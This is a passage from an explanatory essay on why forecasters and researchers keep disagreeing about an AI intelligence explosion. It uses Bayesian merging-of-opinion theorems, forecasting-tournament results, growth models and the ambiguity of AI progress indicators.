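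Some evidence also suggests that participants updated imperfectly. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some later lowered their estimates because politicians had started paying attention. The concerned group also estimated the probability of catastrophe if two AI disasters occurred, the second larger than the first. Their median estimate was 37% when they had ten minutes to think and 17% when they had an hour. The organisers also had to discard 13 logically inconsistent forecasts, about 2% of the total.

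The study can't show how much of the remaining gap is stubbornness, because a stubborn person and a coherent person with an extreme prior would both have changed their views little. Limited movement also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the researchers who had worked with opponents in this way reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

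Convergence was also less likely because the organisers selected people with extreme views, and the sceptics had already stayed below 1% in a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments. With 11 people on each side, many of the crux rankings could be due to chance. The result is good evidence that long, well-informed discussion can fail to produce agreement, but it is little evidence of how often it fails among people with less extreme views.

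Another problem is that people can interpret the wording of a question differently. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine a machine defying governments, while a sceptic imagines a technicality. They can then appear to disagree about what an event would mean when they are actually picturing different events. Even the best crux has this problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong found the crux's criteria confusing, and noted that one version of the requirements would be far harder to meet than the others for a model built to run on specialised servers.

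### Whether near-term surprises changed long-run views

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated AI. A companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

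| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts forecast all four outcomes better than the other group did. The Olympiad result alone favours their forecast by a likelihood ratio of 8.6/2.3, or 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for the four outcomes gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence, because one general surge in AI progress could have produced all of them. Someone undecided between the two groups' views of near-term AI progress should have moved towards the experts' view.

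Across the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so short-run accuracy doesn't show that the experts are right about catastrophe. The lack of correlation may be partly because the questions covered much more than AI. For instance, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off on the cost of green hydrogen and how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air.

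The comparison also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. It uses risk estimates from 2022, which people gave before they could know how wrong they would be about AI. The best available clue is what the 2023 participants said they would do. One of their questions was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 10%.

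By their own forecasts, AI solving such a problem should barely change either group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% if AI solved one and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't, so a success would have left them slightly less worried.

The answers to some cruxes will be disputed. Another crux was whether AI would forecast more accurately than a team of superforecasters by 2030. The institute has since announced that several AI models are "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters". In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the comparison uses human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI models have kept improving. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the fixed human baseline is still a weakness.

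A direct test is due in 2030, when a new survey of the tournament's superforecasters is meant to resolve one of the cruxes. In 2023 the sceptics gave a 5% chance that the median superforecaster would by then put the risk from AI at 5% or more, while the concerned group gave a 30% chance.

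## When shared data brings different starting beliefs together

The forecasters of 2023 exchanged arguments for eight weeks but received little new data, whereas people who follow AI progress get new benchmark scores and laboratory figures every month. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that a shared stream of data brings observers with different priors to the same predictions, as long as their priors are compatible. This result, known as the *merging of opinions*, complements Aumann's theorem, which covers people who share a prior but have different information.

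### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Suppose Alma and Gregor both see the same endless sequence of observations x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, perhaps one benchmark result a month. Write P(A) for the probability Alma gives to an event A in that sequence, and Q(A) for the probability Gregor gives it. Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if

P(A) = 0 implies Q(A) = 0, for every event A

In other words, Alma doesn't rule out anything that Gregor considers possible. After n observations, let dₙ be the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the rest of the sequence:

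dₙ = largest value, over all A, of |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|

If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ goes to zero with probability 1 under Q. Gregor should therefore be certain that his predictions and Alma's will converge. For Alma to be certain of this too, P must also be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, which means neither rules out what the other considers possible.

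The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* divides the probability Gregor gave to the data so far by the probability Alma gave to it. This ratio changes whenever one of them predicts an observation better than the other. Under Alma's beliefs, the ratio's expected next value always equals its current value, and a ratio with this property eventually settles at a limit. Absolute continuity ensures that Gregor expects the limit to be above zero. Once the ratio has settled, neither of them can predict new data much better than the other, so their predictions must be nearly the same.

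The theorem concerns predictions of observations, and people can agree on those while disagreeing about causes. Alma might credit AI for a rising capabilities index while Gregor credits chip purchases. If both explanations always predict the same index values, no amount of index data will show which is right. They would need data for which the explanations make different predictions, such as progress at a laboratory whose computing power stayed flat.

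It also doesn't guarantee how close the observers will be by any particular date. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin, which lands heads 65% of the time. The sceptic starts as if they had already seen one head in nine tosses, and the optimist as if they had seen eight, so they first give heads a probability of 11% and 89%. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss are about 63.5% and 64.7%. But dₙ has only fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, so they still differ by 23 percentage points on some statement about the coin's long-run behaviour. Halving that distance takes about four times as many tosses.

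### Agreeing about next month but not about the long run

Kalai and Lehrer (1992) distinguish strong merging from weak merging. Strong merging, which Blackwell and Dubins proved, requires agreement about every future event, however distant. Weak merging requires agreement only about the near future, such as the next observation.

Opinions that merge weakly can still differ greatly about the whole sequence of observations. For example, Gregor is sure that a coin is fair, while Alma is sure that the chance of heads on toss n is 50% plus 30/√n percentage points. Their forecasts differ by 3 points on the 100th toss and by 0.3 points on the 10,000th, so their opinions merge weakly. But the small differences add up over an endless sequence, and some statements about the whole sequence remain certain for one of them and impossible for the other.

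The feedback claim raises a similar difficulty because it is about the long run. Suppose AI does all the research, β is 0.4 and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months. The second doubling takes 11.8 months if r is 1.05, so progress accelerates, and 12.2 months if r is 0.95, so progress slows. The two forecasts differ by about ten days, which no existing index could detect. The eleventh doubling takes 10.4 months in the first case and 13.8 months in the second. Observers could therefore agree closely about next year's models while disagreeing about whether the loop sustains itself.

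Even weak merging depends on compatible priors. Miller and Sanchirico showed in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) how rare these are if any prior is allowed. They imagine picking two people at random, under a very broad definition of "at random", and showing them an endless sequence of zeros and ones. The probability that the two ever come to agree about the next digit is zero. Almost surely, each is certain that the sequence belongs to a set that the other considers impossible.

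Most participants in the AI dispute look at the same trend lines, and many use the same growth models, so their priors aren't random picks from every conceivable set of beliefs. If Alma and Gregor both consider every value of r between 0.3 and 3 possible, and differ only in how likely they find each value, their priors are compatible. Miller and Sanchirico show that this compatibility comes from the shared model, not from coherent updating alone. They conclude that theories of learning need substantive restrictions on beliefs, ideally based on experiments with people.

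### Why the gap can widen first

Alma and Gregor initially gave the feedback claim probabilities of 50% and 1%. Suppose they agree on how probable each piece of evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false, though real observers often don't. The table shows the probability each would reach after seeing evidence of different strengths.

| Bayes factor | Alma | Gregor | Gap in percentage points | Log odds, base 10 (Alma, Gregor) |
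|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9% | 0.1% | 9 | −1, −3 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 50% | 1% | 49 | 0, −2 |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 82 | 1, −1 |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 49 | 2, 0 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% | 9 | 3, 1 |

Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 pushes Alma and Gregor almost as far apart as any evidence can, since the gap between them is largest at a factor of √99, or about 9.95. The gap returns to its original size only at a factor of about 100. Evidence against the claim brings them together immediately, because Gregor is already near zero and Alma moves towards him. So if the evidence favours acceleration and everyone updates correctly, we should expect the gap between the two camps to widen at first.

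The last column explains the pattern. Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log Bayes factor

The same evidence adds the same amount to Alma's and Gregor's log odds, so the gap between them stays at log 99, or about 2. Their probabilities come together only because both are approaching 100%, where a large difference in odds is a small difference in probability. That difference can still matter. If Alma is at 99.9% and Gregor is at 91%, both would bet on the claim, but Gregor sees a 9% chance that it is false, about 90 times Alma's, so he would pay far more for insurance against a slowdown.

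*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes a related effect among people with many connected beliefs. In its model, shared evidence can bring two people's overall systems of belief closer together while their probabilities for one important claim move further apart. Someone who tracks only that claim would not see that the two people had moved closer overall.

### Zero or a small number

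If Gregor had started at zero, his row would never change, because zero odds multiplied by any Bayes factor are still zero. A *dogmatic prior* gives probability zero to something another observer thinks possible. Such a prior breaks the condition of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem in one direction only. If the claim is false, Alma will learn this and come to share Gregor's predictions, since she gave his view a 50% chance. If it is true, he will keep making bad predictions forever. Gregor can therefore be certain that they will eventually agree, while Alma gives agreement only a 50% chance.

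A prior of one in a billion isn't dogmatic, but it takes a Bayes factor of a billion to raise it to 50%. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 1,000 raises it to just one in a million. One practical test is to ask someone what evidence would change their mind. Someone with a tiny prior can name some, though it would have to be extremely strong, while someone with a dogmatic prior can't name any.

The probability someone has in mind when they call an intelligence explosion impossible depends partly on what they mean by an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define one as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. The simple growth law produces this when r is above 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. But an observer can reasonably give this zero probability, since no physical machine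 can become infinitely capable.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to reach than models from economics suggest. The generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, must shrink rapidly towards zero. This can't happen if every new model still takes some weeks to train and test. Self-sustaining acceleration requires much less, and Ord also identifies forms of growth that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity at a fixed date. A person can therefore rule out infinite growth and still give the feedback claim a probability of 1%, 20% or 50%.

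Prominent sceptics assign the claims they doubt a small probability rather than zero. In the subtitle of his essay on lossy self-improvement, Lambert stated flatly that self-improvement "doesn't lead to fast takeoff". Six months later, in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he wrote that he was highly uncertain and that "foundational, imagination-based AI breakthroughs" would change his view. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much too weak, but adds that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

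Interviews with researchers also suggest that dogmatic priors are uncommon among experts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, but only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. In 22 interviews, participants discussed milestones to watch for or evidence that would change their minds. One professor suggested an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. The sample isn't representative, since the interviewers invited 182 people and deliberately looked for a range of opinions. Still, if dogmatic priors were common among experts, that search should have found more people who held them.

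Certainty in the other direction is just as dogmatic. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which left no room for evidence that it might not.

### Reasons to start high

Good's argument, which Salvaggio quotes in full, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

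This is a good reason to expect a loop, but it doesn't determine how strong the loop is. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives a counterexample in which a machine improves itself at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence after time T then grows roughly like T·log T, which is barely faster than a straight line, so no explosion follows even though every machine designs a better successor. The post argues that machine design plausibly has such diminishing returns, as chess does, and that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion.

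Economic growth models provide another argument for a high prior. Cunningham and colleagues trace the literature applying them to self-improving AI back to a 2017 paper in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which automation makes growth accelerate. The models don't show that AI meets those conditions, but they make accelerating growth an ordinary possibility within accepted economics.

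The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted at length in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), makes a more recent argument based on mathematics. He points out that in 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, while in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research will go the same way, because it too has answers a machine can check and rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

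The progress in mathematics is strong evidence that AI could do most of the research, which earlier sceptics doubted. It is weaker evidence about r, which depends on how quickly further gains get harder. Ideas are also easier to test in mathematics than in AI research. A computer can check a proof with little computation, while a new training method may need thousands of chips for weeks before anyone knows whether it works.

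*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to warn that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. Because "could" is compatible with a probability of 5% or 60%, the warning is stronger evidence against Gregor's 1% than for Alma's 50%.

### Reasons to start low

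The economic record is also a reason for low priors. As Cunningham and colleagues note, steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas show that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress has also taken more resources than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But r can still be above 1 when ideas get harder to find.

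Limits on computing power are a more direct objection. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that sceptics often focus on hardware, and 11 of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed named computing power as a constraint. How much it matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists often write research effort R as

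R = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, including AI labour, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose AI multiplies labour by 100 while the chips stay the same. If the elasticity is 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold. If it is 0.5, effort only doubles, and even infinite labour couldn't raise it further. Nearly the same AI system could therefore drive an explosion or a brief improvement, depending on one number.

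Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using two versions of the model and data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Both economists later joined Cunningham's team, which calls the findings inconclusive in its paper. One open question is whether useful experiments must get bigger as models do. If they must, a fixed stock of chips would allow fewer and fewer experiments. Because the evidence is inconclusive, an observer's estimate of the elasticity depends heavily on their prior.

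Lambert argues that friction comes from organisations as well as chips. In his Interconnects essay, he says agents are good at improving a single number, but building a leading model means improving many at once without making any of them worse. He recalls the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, which never changed how he worked. He also asks how many people could think of 300 useful tasks a day for their agents. By September he accepted that designing and testing experiments might soon go ten times faster, but he still expected people's ability to form hypotheses and understand results to improve only slightly. AI would then mainly help laboratories keep up their pace as each further step takes more resources.

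These frictions are plausible, and 15 of the 25 interviewees made a similar distinction between carrying out research and having good ideas. But the argument depends on humans continuing to choose what to try. If AI learns to do that well, the worst bottleneck disappears, and the comparison with AutoML becomes much weaker because AutoML could never write a research plan.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He cites a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate implies a much smaller shortfall, because 9% is more than half of the required 15%. Doubling one uncertain input can close that gap, but not the one Naam estimates.

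Turning either estimate into a probability requires an assumption about how wrong it could be. Suppose there is about a two-in-three chance that an estimate of the loop's strength is within a factor of two of the truth, with errors following a bell curve centred on the estimate on a logarithmic scale. A fivefold shortfall then implies a 1% chance that the loop is already strong enough, which is Gregor's prior, while a shortfall of 15/9 implies 23%. If the two-in-three range is a factor of three instead, those chances rise to 7% and 32%. Two people can therefore accept Naam's arithmetic and still give probabilities that differ sevenfold because one trusts it more.

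In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham review the main reasons acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". This conclusion is consistent with their estimate that the loop is currently too weak. It rules out a prior of zero but doesn't by itself make 50% more reasonable than 5%.

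Some published forecasts are much closer together than Alma's and Gregor's. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025 on whether growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 3, compared with 99 for Alma and Gregor. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 would raise the two medians to 71% and 47%, and a factor of 100 would raise them to 96% and 90%. The survey question is about pace, and a tripling would not by itself show feedback because bigger chip purchases could also produce it.

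### Laboratories and universities

Where people work predicts their starting beliefs fairly well. Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants also said their colleagues tended to agree with them.

Participants gave several explanations. One current or former company researcher stressed having watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections "turn out to be false". Others said that believers in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, and that companies have to impress investors. Several participants said that decades of broken promises about AI have made scepticism a habit in universities, where talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a career.

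Only the first of these is evidence about AI, and laboratory researchers can share much of it by describing which objections failed and when. Selection, funding and professional habit would shape opinions the same way whether r was 0.5 or 2. An academic who discounts a laboratory researcher's confidence because of these influences should also ask how much of their own doubt comes from a culture that rewards criticism.

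## Doubt about what the signals mean

Alma and Gregor have usually agreed on how strong each piece of evidence is and differed only in their priors. Real observers also differ in their *signal models*, meaning their views of how an indicator would behave if the feedback claim were true and if it were false. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that people who are unsure of their signal models can disagree forever, even if they share endless data.

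### What endless data can show

In the simplest version, the feedback claim is either true (state A) or false (state B). Every month both observers see the same signal, which is *a* if a leading laboratory reports faster progress than the month before and *b* if it doesn't. In each state *a* has a fixed long-run frequency, but the observers don't know what it is. Each observer therefore has a curve f(p|A), whose height at p shows how plausible they find the frequency p if A is true, and another curve f(p|B) for B. The area under each curve is 1.

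Suppose that r of the first n signals are *a*. If A is true, an observer's probability for that sequence is

P(data | A) = ∫ p^r · (1−p)^(n−r) · f(p|A) dp

This averages the probability of the sequence over every frequency the observer thinks possible. The term p^r · (1−p)^(n−r) peaks at the observed frequency, and the peak narrows as data accumulate. If 70% of the signals are *a*, nearly all the weight lies within about 9 points of 70% after 100 months, and within about 1 point after 10,000. In the end only the height of the curve at the observed frequency, ρ, matters. The integral is then close to f(ρ|A) multiplied by a factor that depends only on the data. The same factor appears for B, so it cancels in Bayes' rule:

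final odds = prior odds × f(ρ|A) / f(ρ|B)

If both curves are above zero everywhere, a condition called *full support*, the ratio is finite. An endless stream of signals then provides no more evidence than a single report with that ratio as its Bayes factor.

The result is different when observers know how the signal behaves. If both are certain that *a* has a frequency of 70% in state A and 30% in state B, each *a* multiplies their odds by 7/3 and each *b* multiplies them by 3/7. A hundred months with 70 *a* signals give a Bayes factor of about 500 trillion, and the factor keeps growing, so it eventually outweighs any prior above zero. By contrast, with full support and a shared ratio of 9, Alma would go from 50% to 90% and Gregor from 1% to about 8%, and they would stay there.

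They can also start with the same belief and end up far apart. Suppose both start at 50% and the observed frequency is 70%. At that frequency Alma's curves have heights of 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so her ratio is 9 and she ends at 90%. Gregor's heights are reversed, so his ratio is 1/9 and he ends at 10%. He might reason that a laboratory with a self-sustaining loop would keep quiet to protect its lead, while one without it would publicise every good month to impress investors. Further months at the same frequency change neither estimate.

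In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart get the same split from one toss of a fair coin. In their example, a claim is true if the coin lands heads and a statement G is true, or if it lands tails and G is false. One person gives G a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%, so both start at 50% for the claim. When they see heads, the first moves to 90% and the second to 10%. G determines what the toss means, just as the signal models determine what the laboratory reports mean. According to *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), earlier results suggest that shared evidence pushes Bayesians apart only if they are unsure about something besides the disputed question.

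### Agreeing on the next signal

This is consistent with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Full support means that neither Alma nor Gregor rules out any pattern of signals that the other considers possible, so their predictions must merge. Both now put the probability of seeing *a* next month at 70%, but they still disagree about the state, which they never observe.

Their forecasting records can't settle the disagreement either. Before the data arrived, Alma's average curve height at 70% was 1 (half of 1.8 plus half of 0.2). Gregor's was also 1, so they predicted the data equally well. Statisticians call a quantity *unidentified* if different values of it, combined with different assumptions about the signal, produce exactly the same data. Liang describes a case in which state A with one meaning of the signal and state B with the opposite meaning both produce an endless run of *a*. Even observers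 who know the entire run can't tell which combination produced it.

Acemoglu and colleagues defend the assumption that people are unsure what their signals mean by arguing that complete certainty leads to strange behaviour. Suppose an observer is certain that *a* appears 70% of the time if the state is A and 30% of the time otherwise. If *a* then appears 95% of the time for a century, the observer must put the excess down to luck and conclude that the state is A. Most people would instead start to doubt the signal. Evidence that seems to favour a claim can therefore become less convincing as it accumulates. For example, inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites in a country may suspect a secret weapons programme, but they will suspect their instruments if they find it in every building.

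### How little doubt is enough

Even slight doubt about what the signals mean can leave two observers in substantial disagreement. The fragility theorem shows that, for every model in which the observers know how the signals behave, there is a way to add an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty that makes both almost certain they will end up with substantially different beliefs.

Suppose Alma is 99% sure that the frequency of *a* will be within half a percentage point of 75% if the feedback claim is true, and within half a point of 25% if it is false. Gregor is just as sure of 77% and 23%. Each reserves the last 1% for the possibility that the signal is meaningless and any frequency is equally likely. The frequency turns out to be 75%. For Alma, this result is about 9,900 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so she becomes practically certain of the claim. For Gregor,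 75% is outside both ranges and equally likely whether the claim is true or false. He decides that the signal is meaningless, and his probability for the claim stays at 1%.

Both could predict this. Alma is almost sure that the frequency will fall where she expects, so she expects to learn the truth and expects Gregor to learn nothing. Gregor likewise expects to learn the truth and expects Alma to stay at 50%.

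The proof works the same way. Alma only has to trust her own signal model to expect that she will learn the truth. To expect agreement, she also needs Gregor's curves to favour the right state at the frequency she expects. The proof narrows both observers' ranges and reduces the chance of a meaningless signal, while keeping the ranges from overlapping. Each observer's confidence in learning the truth approaches 100%, but the other observer's ratio at the frequency the first expects stays at 1. The disagreement in the example requires both a difference in the expected frequencies and some doubt about them. If Alma and Gregor had no doubt, 75% and 77% would lead them to the same conclusion.

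These expectations can change how people act. Acemoglu and colleagues consider an asset that pays only if a claim is true, say $100. Its owner gives the claim a probability of 1/3, and a potential buyer gives it 2/3. If the buyer pays $33 now, their expected profit is $33. If they wait for the data, they expect a 2/3 chance of becoming certain that the claim is true while the owner still sells at $33, which raises their expected profit to about $44. So the buyer waits. If both knew how the signals behaved, they would trade at once.

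Lasting disagreement can also follow a long period of apparent agreement. A few dozen signals are too few to distinguish a frequency of 75% from one of 75.2%, so at first both observers treat them as evidence for the same state. As the exact frequency becomes clear, the observer who expected a slightly different one begins to doubt the signal. In one of the paper's simulations, the uncertainty is about one part in a thousand and the priors are again 2/3 and 1/3. Expected disagreement falls at first, begins to rise quickly after about 30 observations and eventually approaches 56 percentage points, compared with 33 at the start. With monthly data, 30 observations would take two and a half years.

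### Which doubts leave lasting disagreement

Under the theorem, whether a small doubt has this effect depends on the *tails* of an observer's curve. The tails describe how much less plausible a large error is than a moderate one.

Suppose Alma expects a frequency of 70% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, while Gregor expects 80% and 20%. The observed frequency is 70%. Gregor's prediction is off by 10 points if the claim is true and by 50 points if it is false. How strongly the observation favours the claim for him depends on how much less likely he considers a 50-point error than a 10-point one. The table compares a normal (bell-shaped) curve, which has thin tails, with a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has fat tails.

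| Width of Gregor's error curve | His Bayes factor with thin tails | His Bayes factor with fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 160,000 | 13 |
| 5 points | 7 × 10²⁰ | 20 |
| 1 point | about 10⁵²¹ | 24.8 |
| Approaching zero | no limit | 25 |

With thin tails, the surprise becomes stronger evidence for one state as Gregor's expectations become more precise, and he ends up agreeing with Alma. With fat tails, a 50-point error is always at least 1/25 as plausible as a 10-point one. If Gregor started at 1%, he would end at 20% while Alma approached certainty. If he started at 50%, he would end at 96%, so most of the lasting gap in this example comes from his low prior.

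Fat tails are a reasonable way to describe the beliefs of someone who doesn't know how unsure to be, because a normal curve turns into a t-distribution when its width is uncertain. Observers of AI are often in this position, since they can't say whether an indicator is typically wrong by 5 points or by 30. But their doubts are also large, so the finite ratio in the basic formula is enough to explain why they disagree, without the fragility theorem.

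### Biased indicators and moving targets

Many AI indicators are quantities, and the main worry about them is bias. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) models a signal as the sum of the true value, a constant bias and random noise. Averaging many signals removes the noise but not the bias, so observers can learn only the sum of the true value and the bias. How they divide that sum depends on their initial beliefs.

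Suppose that a laboratory's staff report, survey after survey, that AI makes them 60% more productive. Alma initially expected a true gain of 40% and no bias. Gregor expected a true gain of 10% and a bias of 20 points. If each considers the truth and the bias unrelated, then in the long run

final estimate = initial estimate + w × (survey average − expected survey average)

where w is the observer's variance for the true gain divided by the sum of their variances for the gain and the bias. Alma's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 20 points for the gain and 10 for the bias, so w is 0.8 and she ends at 56%. Gregor's figures are the reverse, so w is 0.2 and he ends at 16%. The gap between them grows from 30 points to 40, although both now expect the next survey to say 60%.

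If Gregor also thought that laboratories exaggerate most when their real progress is worst, a high survey result could lower his estimate. Suen calls this "defiant learning". He also finds that initial disagreement can persist when everyone expects the same bias, and even when the signals are unbiased, if people aren't sure that they are. Loh and Phelan (2018) find a similar problem among people who can't keep track of every combination of possibilities. Two such people who see identical information may disagree forever, and their disagreement may grow as they receive more of it.

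Voters, too, can follow Bayes' rule without coming to agree. Bullock (2007), in *Bayesian Updating of Political Beliefs*, shows that to agree they must also interpret messages in the same way, rely on the same messages, and receive enough of them to outweigh their priors. The quantity they are estimating must also stay constant. Some political scientists had assumed that unbiased Bayesians would come to agree, and so took the failure of Republicans and Democrats to converge as proof of partisan bias.

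The last condition matters for anything that grows, such as the pace of AI progress. In one of Bullock's simulations, two people see the same messages, interpret them identically and know that the quantity tends to grow by 10% each period. This growth widens any gap between their estimates by 10% each period, so the gap shrinks only if the new message narrows it by more. The estimates eventually converge, but because the messages are very noisy, they first move further apart for eleven periods and are closer than at the start only from the 22nd. A later article, *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion*, concludes that disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias.

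### Three indicators of AI progress

The two camps differ most in what signals they would expect to see without self-sustaining acceleration. The table simplifies their expectations for three common indicators.

| Indicator | What the acceleration camp expects if acceleration is absent | What the gradual camp expects if acceleration is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark that is nearing its maximum score | Scores rise at their old pace, and each harder replacement lasts about as long as the one before | Scores still rise quickly, because laboratories buy more chips and train for the tests that people watch |
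| Survey of laboratory staff | Reported gains level off once AI handles the easy tasks | Reported gains keep rising, because staff like the tools and overlook the time they spend checking the output |
| Share of code written by AI | The share stays well below 100%, because research code is too difficult | The share approaches 100%, because writing code was never the main constraint on research |

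Suppose that all three indicators rise quickly. If acceleration were under way, both camps might give each rise a 90% chance. If it were not, Alma might give each rise a 30% chance and Gregor 80%. Each rise then has a Bayes factor of 3 for her and about 1.1 for him. If the indicators were independent, the three rises together would move Alma's probability of acceleration from 50% to 96% and Gregor's from 1% to 1.4%. The indicators are not independent, so Alma's probability should rise less than this.

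Scores also become harder to interpret as a benchmark nears its maximum. Suppose that a model's ability improves by the same amount every six months. Its scores on a typical test might be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains first grow from 15 points to 23 and then shrink to 7. An observer could mistake the first half of this steady progress for acceleration and the second half for a slowdown.

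The main difficulty with staff surveys is the unknown bias that Suen describes. Even if both camps agree that staff overstate their gains, as Anthropic's staff probably did, repeating the survey won't show by how much.

Code counts are more objective, but their meaning is just as uncertain. The share of code written by AI can't exceed 100%, so, like a benchmark score, it eventually stops being informative. The total amount of code can keep growing simply because code has become easy to produce, and people now ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write.

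### Ways to reduce the doubt

Observers can learn about an indicator by checking it against another measure, as some productivity studies do when they compare staff surveys with timed tasks. In Suen's model, a single unbiased measurement of the true gain would expose part of the bias, and enough such measurements would end the disagreement. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who pass information to one another. Even with a common prior, they can end up with different beliefs unless someone removes the noise in their messages or tells them how much there is.

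How well such checks work depends on what outsiders can see. *Learning about Informativeness* (Huang, 2024) studies people who each receive a private signal from the same source and then act in turn. An observer who saw the signals would eventually learn whether the source was informative, but one who sees only the actions may never learn this, because people tend to follow those who acted before them. The second observer does learn it if an uninformative source produces extreme signals more often than an informative one would, since these signals keep leading people to break with the majority. Outsiders who see laboratories hire staff and buy chips, but can't see their experiments, are in a similar position.

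Both camps can use past data to check how surveys and benchmarks behave without self-sustaining acceleration, if they agree that it was absent in, say, 2022. Nobody has data from a period when both camps agree that it was present, so their views of what the indicators would do in that case rest on theory.

The truth may also become obvious without the indicators. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that observers see only signals, but a strong feedback loop would soon have effects that nobody could attribute to survey bias. A loop with r just above 1, however, could go unnoticed for years. If there is no loop, no single event will reveal its absence, because Alma can always say that the loop hasn't started yet.

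A more basic objection is that some signal models are unreasonable. Bullock accepts this. He thinks any standard of rational thinking should include Bayes' rule, but that the rule permits too much by itself, and he recommends adding restrictions on how people may interpret evidence.

One such restriction would restore agreement. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006), an earlier version of the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, shows that two people will eventually agree if both are certain that *a* will make up more than half of the signals in state A and less than half in state B, because they then only have to count the signals. This condition is stronger than agreeing that good news favours acceleration. The 2016 paper constructs cases in which more *a* signals never count against A for either person, yet each still sees a real chance of lasting disagreement. The two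 camps would need to agree on a dividing line, such as a rate of software progress on a fixed stock of chips that is impossible without strong feedback.

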